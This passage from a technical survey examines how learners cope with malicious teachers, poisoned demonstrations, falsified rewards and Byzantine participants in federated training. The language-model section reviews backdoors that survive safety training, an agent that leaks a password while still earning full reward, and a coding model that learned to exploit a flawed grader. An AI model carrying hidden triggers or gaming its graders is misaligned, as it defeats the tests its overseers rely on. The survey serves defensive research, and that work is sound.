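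Testing promising teachers more often reduces exposure to malicious ones only if the malicious ones earn low returns. An attacker who performs well on most episodes is tested more often and so gets more control. Testing in a simulator removes the physical danger, but the results are useful only if it reproduces the conditions in which the teacher misbehaves.

### Faults that the trials never reach

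Trials can miss rare faults, just as a small trusted set can miss rare differences between policies. If a teacher fails badly in one episode out of 10,000, the learner needs about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. The 1,200 episodes from the ranking test would give the learner an 11% chance of seeing it.

Even then, a complete failure once in 10,000 episodes would lower the average return by at most 0.0001. By the formula above, ranking ten teachers separated by a gap that small would take about 1.2 billion episodes per teacher. Developers therefore have to examine individual failures as well as averages.

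These numbers apply only if the fault occurs at random. If an attacker has tied the fault to a trigger that never appears in testing, running more episodes will not expose it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about language models that operate software tools.

### Whether reward training removes planted behaviour

Developers often train a language model first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. If reinforcement learning reliably removed whatever bad teachers had planted during imitation, poisoned demonstrations would matter much less.

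Early evidence suggested that a reward signal does not remove harmful behaviour a model has already been taught. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) planted behaviours in language models, such as writing insecure code when a trigger was present. The behaviours survived reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. They also survived further imitation of good answers and training against inputs that made the model misbehave.

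*sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* complicates this result. It describes a later attempt to reproduce the set-up with two Llama models, using only further imitation to remove the behaviour. Whether this worked depended on the model, how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights). Training on pirate-style answers seemed to remove the backdoor from most of the models, but it came back when the researchers trained them to speak normally again, so the pirate training had apparently only suppressed it.

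Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured the effects of imitation learning and reinforcement learning separately. They planted a harmful command in three coding models, which at first issued it every time the trigger appeared. Training the models to imitate clean examples of coding work reduced this rate to between 7% and 20%. Reinforcement learning on real software problems then changed each model's rate by at most one percentage point. In a second test, with the trigger placed earlier in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but that test had only 100 trials, so the increase could be chance. Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can prepare a model so that much more of the planted behaviour survives both stages of training.

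Rewards may leave a backdoor in place because reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of actions according to the rewards they earn when the model tries them. If the trigger never appears in training, the model never tries the planted action and never loses reward for it. Even when the trigger appears, a reward for finishing the task may not penalise a harmful step along the way, so an agent that leaks a password and then fixes the software fault can still earn the full reward. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) therefore suggests scoring intermediate steps as well. Its backdoored agents did better on ordinary tasks than models without the extra training, so a developer who monitored only performance would have reason to keep them.

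Reward training can work better when developers know the fault and can provoke it. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, taught two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. They then tried to remove the habit using 1,000 questions with such hints. The table shows how often a hint turned a correct answer into the suggested wrong one:

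| | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 19.8% |
| After learning to cheat | 70.3% | 71.9% |
| Imitating correct answers | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 74.8% |
| Brief imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 1.6% |

Reinforcement learning alone worked on the larger model but failed on the smaller one, whose accuracy on questions without hints also fell from 46.8% to 25.1%. The algorithm, GRPO, samples four answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all four cheat, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. That may explain why a brief period of imitation, which gives the model some correct answers to reinforce, helped so much.

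PEARL, the method He and colleagues propose, starts some attempts partway through a recorded cheating answer and rewards the model for recovering. Like DAgger, it is based on the idea that a learner should practise in the states its mistakes lead to. The results usually lasted through further training. However, when the researchers retrained the smaller model on a large amount of the original cheating data, plain imitation of correct answers held up better than PEARL.

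Developers who don't know the trigger can't build such a training set. Huang, Puri and colleagues tried an indirect method that uses imitation without rewards. They planted a second backdoor, with a trigger they knew, and then trained the model to ignore that trigger. Planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments, and removing the second erased almost all the remaining originals. The models' internal activity still contained traces of the old trigger, though, so it is hard to be sure the behaviour had gone for good.

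### Learning from bad demonstrations without copying them

A learner with a reward signal can also use recordings to learn what actions lead to, instead of copying them. If the recordings include accurate rewards, a bad demonstration can show which actions to avoid.

*Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared behaviour cloning with TD3+BC on a task in which a robot opens a drawer and half of the data came from a random policy. Behaviour cloning failed, but TD3+BC learned a good policy from the same recordings. TD3+BC estimates the value of each action and trains the policy to prefer high-value actions while staying fairly close to the recorded ones.

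The drawer task has a sparse reward, meaning the robot scores only when it succeeds. Sparse rewards make it harder to compare teachers. If the best teacher succeeds once in 1,000 episodes and the others never do, the learner needs about 3,000 episodes from the best one for a 95% chance of seeing even one success. A learner that explores alone may never succeed, and so never get a reward to learn from.

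*Fill in the Blanks* (2025) gave a reinforcement learner 1, 5, 10 or 50 demonstrations of a task with a sparse reward, and a single successful demonstration was enough for it to solve the task. When the paper replaced ten optimal demonstrations with ten inefficient but successful ones, learning was slower on the simulated robot HalfCheetah and the final result was slightly worse in LunarLander, but the learner still solved both tasks.

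A sparse reward can also identify failed demonstrations. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) uses demonstrations to choose goals for the learner to practise reaching, and trains its goal predictor only on those that earned the success reward. Because the learner doesn't copy the demonstrator's actions, it can find a better route to a goal than the demonstrator took.

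The quality of demonstrations still matters when rewards are available. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) compared two sets of demonstrations for a task in which a robot has to look for an object before handling it. Four operators supplied 195 demonstrations with a success rate of 60%, and one expert supplied 50 with a success rate of 94%. Every method did better with the expert's smaller set, including two that give more weight to actions with better outcomes. The improvement may come partly from the consistency of a single operator.

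A reward signal also protects against bad demonstrations only in the aspects of behavior it measures. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) describes agents meant to complete tasks with humanlike movements. On a pen-handling task, their success rate stayed stable even when they learned from only the lowest-reward quarter of the demonstrations. On a door-opening task, however, the distance between their movements and human ones rose from 302 with all the demonstrations to 350 with a random quarter and 414 with the lowest-reward quarter.

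Most of the bad data in these studies were random, noisy or clumsy. For example, *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) creates demonstrations of three quality levels by adding different amounts of noise to a trained policy's actions. Rewards that haven't been falsified should also expose a coordinated wrong action if it lowers the return, but none of these experiments included an attacker who also falsified the rewards.

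### Selecting demonstrations by the robot's own results

Sometimes every demonstration earns full reward, but some are still bad for the learner. A person may be able to pick up a spoon by its edge, while a robot that copies the movement keeps dropping it. In the demonstrations, this grip earns the same reward as one that works for the robot, so telling them apart requires the robot's own results.

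Demo-SCORE, which Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, uses those results in four steps:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run several versions of it, saved at different stages of training, and record which runs succeed.
3. Train small classifiers to predict success from the robot's state, and keep the one that best predicts the results of the last saved version.
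4. Discard demonstrations whose average predicted success is below a threshold, then train a new policy on the rest.

Demo-SCORE's classifier can memorise chance details of particular runs unless it is checked on a different version of the policy. On a simulated task of placing a square nut on a peg, Demo-SCORE raised the average success rate from 79.9% to 94.4%, but only to 88.5% without this check. Adding the robot's own successful runs to the training data, without discarding any demonstrations, gave 88.2%. Demo-SCORE still reached 92.0% with fewer than 100 test runs in total.

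Chen and colleagues also tested the method on four tasks with a real two-armed robot, where the success rate rose by almost 30 percentage points on average. In a harder task, filling a cup with jellybeans, it rose from 0% to 20%. The original policy never completed that task, so the classifier had to learn from how many of the five stages each run completed. If the original policy cannot complete even part of a task, the method has no successes to learn from.

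CUPID, by Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), can learn from failures alone. It estimates how the policy's average return would change if one demonstration had slightly more weight in training. For demonstration $\xi$, the score is

$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a') \in \tau}\;\sum_{(s,a) \in \xi} I\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right].$$

Here $\tau$ is one of the robot's runs, with $R(\tau) = 1$ for success and $-1$ for failure. The influence $I$ estimates how much the log-probability of the robot's action $a'$ in state $s'$ would rise if the recorded pair $(s,a)$ were given more weight. A demonstration therefore gets a low score if it makes the actions the robot took in failed runs more likely. The method calculates $I$ from the policy's gradients, so it doesn't need to retrain the policy for each demonstration.

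In the clearest test, a robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and one third lifted it. Agia and colleagues then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time, so Demo-SCORE could not be used. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and policies trained on its selections succeeded 84–88% of the time.

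In another task, the robot had to pull out a book in a direction that depended on whether a second book lay on top. It had learned to rely partly on the colour of the background, and CUPID raised its success rate from 44% to 84%. Each of these results is based on 25 runs to score the demonstrations and 25 to test the new policy.

DemInf, from *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025), uses neither test runs nor rewards. It measures the mutual information between states $S$ and actions $A$,

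$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S),$$

where $H$ stands for entropy, not the horizon. This is high when the actions vary across the data set but are predictable in any given state. DemInf compresses states and actions into short codes, estimates each pair's contribution from its nearest neighbours, and keeps the demonstrations with the highest average.

Policies trained on DemInf's selections beat those trained on all the data by over 10% on a simulated task of moving a can. On a real task of putting a pen in a cup, using all the data was slightly better. Hejna and colleagues warn that the score can favour a robot that stands still, because a pause is very predictable. The score could also favour a malicious teacher who always takes the same wrong action in the same state, since that is predictable too. In the bin task, DemInf gave the more varied lifting demonstrations lower scores, and the resulting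 policies kept sliding the bin.

### How well the gains hold up

A later comparison found much smaller benefits. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, used 300 successful demonstrations from six people of differing skill. They wrote their own version of CUPID and compared its selections with random ones of the same size, and with simply keeping the shortest recordings. On the square-nut task, a policy trained on all 300 demonstrations succeeded 79.7% of the time. The smaller sets gave these success rates:

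| Demonstrations kept | Random | CUPID | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5% | 62.8% | 63.0% |
| 150 | 70.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| 225 | 76.3% | 82.0% | 80.4% |

CUPID did about as well as choosing demonstrations by length, which requires no test runs. Scoring the demonstrations with CUPID took 36 hours of GPU time. After correction for the number of comparisons, no selected set was significantly better than the full data, although the results are uncertain enough that useful gains remain possible.

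The way researchers test a policy can also create an apparent gain. Keeping the shortest 225 demonstrations seemed to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7% in an early test. Xu and colleagues then changed which saved version of each policy they reported, the number of test runs and the random seed for testing. With the same three training seeds, success instead fell from 80.5% to 79.5% when they kept the shortest demonstrations.

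These results are compatible with the large gains on real robots. Agia and colleagues also found that removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse on the square-nut task. In the bin and book tasks, they deliberately included a strategy or a misleading association that would fail in testing. Selecting demonstrations by test results seems to help most when the data contain a common, specific fault that shows up in the test runs. When the demonstrations differ mainly in skill, discarding the weaker ones may do more harm, by reducing variety, than good.

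Test runs may not always be necessary either. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026) compares a pretrained policy's errors on each candidate demonstration with its errors on examples of the target task. On three benchmarks, this matched the success rates of methods that estimate the effect of training on each demonstration, with much less computation.

None of these studies included hostile teachers. If a demonstration affects the policy only when a trigger is present, it may have little influence on test runs without the trigger, so Demo-SCORE and CUPID would have no basis for discarding it. Both methods also require running a policy that may have copied the bad demonstrations, which carries some of the same risk as running the teachers.

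### When the reward is wrong

More trials make a ranking more reliable only if the reward measures the right thing. Suppose a fault in the maze's scoring gives two points for the wrong exit at the sixth junction and none for the correct one. A perfect teacher then scores 9, and a teacher who goes wrong only at that junction scores 11. More trials only make the learner more certain that the teacher who made the mistake is better.

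A learner can also discover such a fault for itself. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a language model practised coding tasks with a flawed grader and learned to exploit the flaw in 49.8% of cases. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model reduced the cheating, but mostly by preventing the model from learning anything, as its accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the original model's. The paper's own regularisation, a training penalty that discourages unwanted changes, reduced the cheating and kept the gain in accuracy.

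A learner that only imitates good teachers has no grader to exploit. A developer who adds a reward to protect against bad teachers therefore has to trust the reward more than the teachers.

### When someone falsifies the reward

An attacker may be able to alter the reward records or the data used for reward training. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data can plant harmful behaviour in a language model through reinforcement learning.

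Falsified records also undermine the ranking of teachers. An attacker who can alter 1% of the 12,000 returns in the earlier test can change 120 of the runner-up's returns from 0 to 1. This raises the runner-up's average by 0.1, tying it with the best teacher's. Running more episodes does not help as long as the attacker can still alter 1% of the returns.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied the general problem. Their learner has only a fixed set of $N$ recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. An adversary may replace a share $\varepsilon$ of these steps with anything at all. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, every method loses at least the order of

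$$dH\varepsilon$$

in return, where $H$ is the horizon and $d$ is the number of features that describe a state-action pair. If the task is small enough to list every pair separately, $d$ is the number of pairs. The result holds even if the adversary changes only the rewards, and even if the learner chose in advance how often to record each pair.

The proof is similar to the side-branch attack, in which malicious teachers formed a majority in one rarely visited part of the task. Suppose there are 40 state-action pairs and 1% of the data may be false. At least one pair makes up no more than 2.5% of the data, so an adversary who concentrates on it can falsify at least 40% of its records and shift its average reward by 0.4. An action whose true reward is 0.2 lower than a rival's can then appear to be 0.2 higher. The learner can't tell whether the records are honest, so whichever action it chooses,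 it loses 0.2 at every step in one of the two cases, or a fifth of the largest possible return. With 100 pairs, all the records of the rarest pair could be false.

Ordinary robust prediction doesn't have this dependence on $d$. A learner that chooses actions by reward has to estimate many separate rewards from one data set, and an error in any of them can mislead it. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues left open whether imitation learning could avoid the same dependence.

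They also gave a method that nearly reaches the limit when the data cover every part of the task well. It works backwards from the last step, estimating the value of each action with regression that tolerates corrupted samples, and it doesn't require $\varepsilon$ as an input. If coverage is poor, the method subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each estimate so that it avoids actions with little support in the data. Setting this allowance requires $\varepsilon$ or a close upper bound on it.

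Zhang and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this requirement in general. Suppose that 5% of the records concern route A and all show success, while the other 95% concern route B and show success half the time. If the data are clean, A is the better route. If up to 5% of the records are false, every record of A may be false and A may never work. A method that does well on clean data must choose A, so its success rate is 0.5 lower than B's if A never works. A learner that knows 5% may be false can choose B, but it then gives up the better route whenever the data are clean.

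The learner can find out which route is better by trying both. If it takes A and B equally often and an attacker falsifies 5% of all the results, a route A that never works can appear to succeed at most 10% of the time, so B still looks much better. Unlike a learner with a fixed data set, one that chooses its own trials can avoid having only a few records for a route, which an attacker could easily falsify.

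Even with live trials, known methods were limited when Zhang and colleagues wrote. One tolerated a constant, unknown share of corruption, but only with the help of a policy that already visited the important parts of the task. Without such a policy, the best method tolerated a share of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes, or about 0.1% for a million episodes, ignoring constants.

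## Federated methods: filtering what each participant sends

In the methods described so far, whoever trains the learner can see the demonstrations or the rewards. In federated learning, participants keep both private. They send a server only the results of their own training, such as gradients, models or predictions, and the server combines these into a shared policy. Hospitals might work this way because patient records are confidential, and car fleets because video files are too large to send. The server therefore has to judge participants by what they send.

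Most research on bad participants in control tasks concerns federated reinforcement learning rather than imitation. Each participant receives rewards in its own copy of the task, and together they improve one shared policy. They are collaborators more than teachers, since none has to be good at the task when training starts. But a bad participant can do the same damage as a bad teacher by pushing the shared policy in the wrong direction.

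In the usual scheme, the server sends out the current policy, whose parameters are $\theta$. Each participant runs $B$ episodes with it and returns

$$g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} R(\tau_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(\tau_i \mid \theta),$$

where $R(\tau_i)$ is the return of episode $\tau_i$ and $p(\tau_i \mid \theta)$ is its probability under the policy. This gradient estimates the direction in which a small change to $\theta$ raises the average return fastest. The server combines the gradients, takes a step and starts a new round. If the episodes came from teachers instead and every $R$ were 1, the same formula would give the gradient for behaviour cloning. A server could therefore apply the filters below to imitation too, at least in principle.

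### Averages, medians and Krum

The simplest way to combine messages is to average them, but then one participant can move the result anywhere. Suppose that seven honest participants send the numbers 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and three bad ones send −100. The average is −29.3. Robust aggregation rules limit this influence:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. In the example it gives 0.95.
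- The trimmed mean drops the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values of each parameter, where $f$ is the number of bad participants to allow for, and averages the rest. With $f = 3$ it gives 0.925.
- Krum picks one whole message. For each of the $N$ messages, it adds up the squared distances to the $N-f-2$ nearest others, then returns the message with the smallest total. Here it returns 1.0.

Ganesh, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries*, compare such rules by a number $\lambda$. The output of a rule lies no further from the average of the honest messages than $\lambda$ times the largest distance between two honest messages. For ten participants and a policy with more than 40 parameters, their formulas give these values:

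| Rule | $\lambda$, none bad | $\lambda$, three bad |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum diameter averaging | 0 | 0.86 |
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 2.27 |
| Krum | 2 | 2.32 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 3.16 | 3.78 |

Minimum diameter averaging finds the $N-f$ messages that lie closest together and averages them. It has the best guarantee, but the search becomes impractical with many participants. The median and Krum can differ from the honest average even when every participant is honest, because they don't use all the honest data. With every rule, the guarantee weakens as honest messages spread out, which is a problem in reinforcement learning because gradients are very noisy.

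### The two filters of FedPG-BR

*Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduces FedPG-BR (Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Resilience), a method with a filter designed for this noise. The method assumes that the gradient estimate from any single episode lies within a distance $\sigma$ of the true gradient. An honest participant's average over $B$ episodes then also lies within $\sigma$ of the true gradient, so two honest messages are never more than $2\sigma$ apart.

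The wide filter uses this distance directly:

1. Find every message that lies within $2\sigma$ of more than half of all messages.
2. Average these messages, and choose the one nearest to the average as a reference.
3. Keep every message within $2\sigma$ of the reference, and average the messages kept.

The tight filter follows the same steps with a distance of $2\sigma\sqrt{V/B}$, where $V = 2\log(2K/\delta)$ and $K$ is the number of participants. Averages over many episodes vary less than single episodes, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ all honest messages lie this close together. The server tries the tight filter first and switches to the wide one if fewer than $(1-\alpha)K$ messages remain, where $\alpha$ is the share of participants who may be bad. The server therefore needs values for both $\alpha$ and $\sigma$.

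Both filters require fewer than half of the participants to be bad. An honest majority guarantees that every honest message passes step 1. A bad message can pass only if it is close to at least one honest message, which puts it within $3\sigma$ of the true gradient. A bad majority could send nearly identical messages arbitrarily far from the true gradient and be mistaken for the honest group.

Fan and colleagues state that the wide filter never removes an honest participant, but this seems wrong. Suppose the messages are single numbers, the true gradient is 0 and $\sigma = 1$. Of the seven honest participants, six send 1 and one sends −1. Of the three bad participants, two send 3 and one sends 1.2. All ten messages pass step 1, and their average is 1.22, so the reference is the bad participant's 1.2. The filter then removes the honest −1, which is 2.2 away, and keeps both 3s. The remaining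 messages average 1.47, while the honest messages average 0.71.

The damage is still limited, because the reference lies within $3\sigma$ of the true gradient and every message the filter keeps lies within $5\sigma$. A threshold of $4\sigma$ in step 3, which Fan and colleagues attribute to earlier work, would keep every honest message. The constants in the guarantee below would probably grow, but its form should stay the same.

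### How much bad participants cost

After $T$ rounds, Fan and colleagues bound the average squared length of the gradient at the final policy by

$$\frac{C}{T B^{1/3}} + \frac{8\sigma^2}{(1-\alpha)^2 K B} + \frac{96\,\alpha^2\sigma^2 V}{(1-\alpha)^2 B},$$

where $C$ depends on the task and the starting policy. The term with $T$ shrinks as training continues. The term with $K$ is ordinary sampling noise, which falls as more participants share the work. The term with $\alpha^2$ is the cost of bad participants, and recruiting more people does not reduce it if the same share of them is bad.

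The corruption term is $12\alpha^2 K V$ times the sampling term. With ten participants, three of them bad, this ratio is $10.8V$. The theorem requires $\delta \le 1/(5KB)$, so with 48 episodes per participant $V$ is at least 21.6. The corruption term is then more than 230 times as large as the sampling term. Running more episodes per participant shrinks both terms.

A short gradient doesn't mean that the policy is good. It means only that small changes no longer help much, which is also true of a policy stuck at a mediocre solution. Ganesh and colleagues therefore bound the gap between the final policy's return and the best possible return:

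$$J^* - J(\theta_T) \le \text{bias} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{NT}} + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{T}}\right),$$

ignoring logarithms. The bias reflects how well the learner's class of policies can represent good behaviour, and it is very small for large neural networks. The proof also assumes that the policy responds sufficiently to changes in every direction of its parameters. Unlike FedPG-BR, the method doesn't need the server to run episodes of its own.

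With the trimmed mean or minimum diameter averaging, the data that each participant needs are proportional to $1/N + \alpha^2$, ignoring logarithms. The table compares this with what one participant would need alone:

| Participants | None bad | 10% bad | 30% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.1% |

If 30% of participants are bad, the figure can't fall below 9%, even with a million participants. Ganesh and colleagues call this rate optimal, but their lower bound comes from a simpler optimisation problem. They expect it to apply here too but have not proved it.

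### A cost that no filter can remove

Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, prove a similar limit for reinforcement learning itself. They study Q-learning, which keeps a table with the estimated value $Q(s,a)$ of every action in every state. After a participant takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and reaches state $s'$, the new evidence about that entry is

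$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. In most federated versions, participants update their own tables many times between messages. The tables drift apart, which makes a false one harder to recognise. Maity and Mitra freeze the table during each epoch instead. Participants collect evidence, average it for each entry and send the averages. The server then combines them with a form of trimmed mean and updates the table once.

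With $N$ participants and $T$ samples from each, the largest error in the table is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{pNT}} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{pT}},$$

ignoring logarithms and the dependence on $\gamma$. Here $p$ is how often a participant visits the rarest state-action pair. The second term vanishes as each participant collects more data, but it does not shrink with $N$.

To show that a term of order $\alpha/\sqrt{T}$ is unavoidable, they use a task with a single state and action, where only the average reward is unknown. As with plan A and plan B in the maze, they construct two worlds. The true average rewards differ by order $\alpha/\sqrt{T}$, but in each world the bad participants send rewards that hide the difference, so the server can't tell the worlds apart. Any method is therefore wrong by about that much in at least one world, with probability at least one quarter. The argument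 holds even if the server sees every reported reward, so this error isn't caused by keeping the data private. Konstantinov and colleagues found a term of the same form for ordinary prediction.

Maity and Mitra found that averaging became useless on a made-up task with two bad participants among 2,000, while trimming stayed stable. They also tested four standard small tasks with 1,600 to 4,800 participants, of whom at most 1% were bad. On FrozenLake, a grid with slippery squares, tripling the number of participants cut the error from about 0.21 to 0.10 when 0.25% were bad. On blackjack, the improvement stopped at 2,400 participants.

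These tests provide little evidence about larger attacks. Ignoring constants, the ratio of the corruption term to the noise term is $\alpha\sqrt{N}$, which is at most 0.7 in these four tasks. Adding participants helps there because ordinary noise is still the main problem. If 30% of participants were bad, the ratio would be between 12 and 21, and adding more would help much less.

### Participants with different amounts of data

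Participants may also have very unequal amounts of data. If the server weights messages by how much data each participant reports, a bad participant can take control by claiming a huge amount. If it counts everyone equally, it wastes data from the honest participants who have the most. *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with an estimator called Weighted-Clique, which combines batches of any size when some of the sources are bad.

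The approach has two versions, one for recorded data and one for participants who are still exploring. With recorded data, the learner lowers uncertain value estimates, and during exploration it raises them, much as RLPA does for teachers it has rarely tested. Both versions apply to tasks small enough to list every state, and both have near-optimal bounds on how much data they need.

### Tests with three bad participants in ten

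Fan and colleagues tested FedPG-BR on CartPole, LunarLander and HalfCheetah, with three bad participants among ten. In separate tests, the bad participants sent random vectors, acted at random while computing their gradients, or sent −2.5 times the correct gradient. The last attack works well against averaging, because seven correct gradients and three of these average to −0.05 times the correct gradient, so the policy slowly gets worse.

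On HalfCheetah with three bad participants, two federated methods that used plain averaging did worse than a single participant did alone, while FedPG-BR did about as well as it did with ten honest participants.

In another experiment, the attackers had full knowledge of the filter. The three attackers pooled their own honest gradients to estimate the true gradient and $\sigma$, then all sent a vector shifted by three times the estimated $\sigma$, roughly as far as they thought the filter would allow. FedPG-BR did only slightly worse than with ten honest participants and still clearly beat a single honest participant. This is encouraging, but the attackers tried only one kind of shift and didn't search for the most harmful one. The experiments also used $\delta = 0.6$, whereas the theorem requires about 0.0004 or less for HalfCheetah, so they don't test the guarantee under the conditions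 the theorem requires.

Even a poor defence can look good against a weak attack. In *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*, Jordan, Grötschla and colleagues (2024) found that bad participants who acted at random on CartPole barely affected plain averaging. In Fan and colleagues' CartPole tests, the same kind of attack stopped plain averaging from learning at all. The two studies used different base algorithms and different shares of bad participants (23% and 30%), so results from one set-up may not carry over to another.

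### An attack on the direction of learning

*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) introduced a stronger attack, called the Normalized attack. Earlier attacks tried to move the server's combined gradient as far as possible, which doesn't necessarily change its direction. The Normalized attack maximises the angle between the combined gradients with and without the attack. The attackers start from the honest result, add an error that points roughly the opposite way, and adjust the error's size by simulating the server's rule. They then choose the length of their message in the same way. The deviation in each round is subtle, but it accumulates and can lead the policy to a poor solution.

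When nine of 30 participants were malicious, FedPG-BR's score on CartPole fell from 500, the maximum, to 101.4. On LunarLander, the coordinate-wise median's score fell from 219.3 to −33.3. The attackers knew the server's rule and could see every participant's gradients. When they could see only their own, FedPG-BR's score still fell to 242.6. The convergence theorem may well hold during such an attack, because it bounds the gradient's norm, not the loss of return.

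### Voting between separately trained policies

Fang and colleagues' defence splits the participants into groups by a hash of their IDs, a fixed calculation that scatters them roughly at random. Each group trains its own policy with a robust rule. Every policy then outputs an action, and the system takes the most common one. If actions are continuous, the system takes their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them.

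Suppose that in some state, before any attack, the winning action gets $v_1$ votes and the runner-up $v_2$. The attack can't change the decision in that state if the number of bad participants is at most

$$\left\lfloor \frac{v_1 - v_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The reasoning is that a bad participant can corrupt at most one group, and a corrupted group can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up.

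The defence restored FedPG-BR's score on CartPole to 500, but the theorem doesn't explain this result. With five groups, the theorem covers at most two bad participants, even if the vote is unanimous, and the test had nine. It counts any group with a bad participant as lost, but in practice the robust rule inside each group can tolerate a minority of bad participants.

If 30 participants, nine of them bad, are randomly split into five groups of six, three groups will lack an honest majority only if each of those three contains exactly three bad participants. This happens in about 0.6% of random assignments. About 91% of groups would contain at least one bad participant, which fits the finding that voting failed to protect groups that used plain averaging.

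The two layers of protection depend on attackers being scattered across groups. An attacker who can choose IDs could put three bad participants in each of three groups. The defence also did well with 12 bad participants out of 30, but by the same calculation, about a third of random assignments would then leave three or more groups without an honest majority, so a lucky assignment may have contributed to that result.

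For continuous actions, the guarantee is looser. Let $w$ be the largest distance between the system's action and any single policy's proposal before the attack. With $k$ groups and $m$ bad participants, the attack can move the action by at most $2w(k-m)/(k-2m)$. With five groups and two bad participants, the limit is $6w$, which protects the system well only if the policies nearly agree before the attack.

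### Working without a trusted server

All these methods fail if the server itself is bad. Jordan and colleagues remove it by having participants exchange messages directly. This gives a bad participant a new option, because it can send different gradients to different people, whose policies then drift apart. The method, DecByzPG, deals with this in each round as follows:

1. Every participant estimates a gradient and sends it to all the others.
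2. Every participant combines what it received with a robust rule and updates its own policy.
3. The participants exchange their updated policies several times, and each exchange at least halves the largest distance between those of the good participants.

The guarantee requires fewer than a quarter of the participants to be bad, rather than fewer than half. Communication grows with the square of the number of participants, so 13 participants send 156 messages in every exchange. In tests with three bad participants out of 13, DecByzPG did almost as well on CartPole and LunarLander as plain averaging did without an attack. In one of the attacks, the bad participants sent messages that brought the average of all gradients close to zero, which stopped plain averaging from learning CartPole.

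The theory is less favourable. If a fixed share of participants is bad, the bound on how much data each participant needs has the same order as the bound for a basic learner working alone. The bound improves as participants are added if the number of bad ones stays fixed, because their share then falls.

### What honest participants can no longer learn from one another

One objection to robust aggregation is that it removes some of the reason to collaborate. Participants benefit most from others who know something they don't, but a message containing rare knowledge looks unusual, and robust aggregation gives unusual messages little weight.

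Suppose three of ten delivery robots have driven on ice, and their gradients would train the shared policy to slow down there. The other seven have never seen ice, so their gradients are zero for the relevant parameters. Averaging keeps 30% of the three robots' correction, while the median and the trimmed mean with $f = 3$ remove it entirely. A more sophisticated aggregation rule won't solve this in general, because three malicious robots could send the same messages about a danger that doesn't exist, and a server that can't check the messages has to treat both cases alike.

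Fan and colleagues assume that all participants face the same task, and leave different kinds of participants for future work. Honest participants with different aims make the problem worse because their messages are more spread out. Fang and colleagues tested participants whose rewards differed slightly through added noise. Their vote still worked, but these differences don't resemble the gap between robots that have seen ice and robots that haven't.

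Maity and Mitra offer a partial solution. For each state-action pair, the server combines messages only from participants who visit it. The three robots can then teach the others about ice, as long as fewer than half of the participants who report on ice are bad. Each participant counts once per pair, however often it visits. In the side-branch attack, where three malicious teachers made 300 of the 307 visits, the honest teachers would outvote them if at least four had also visited. But the method protects rare knowledge only when several honest participants share it.

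### Sharing demonstrations without sending them

Federated imitation is closer to learning from teachers, because the participants hold demonstrations of behaviour that the learner should copy. In inverse reinforcement learning, they don't have to send these demonstrations. The maximum entropy version needs only average feature totals from the demonstrations, so each participant can send its own averages, and the server can combine them and fit the reward.

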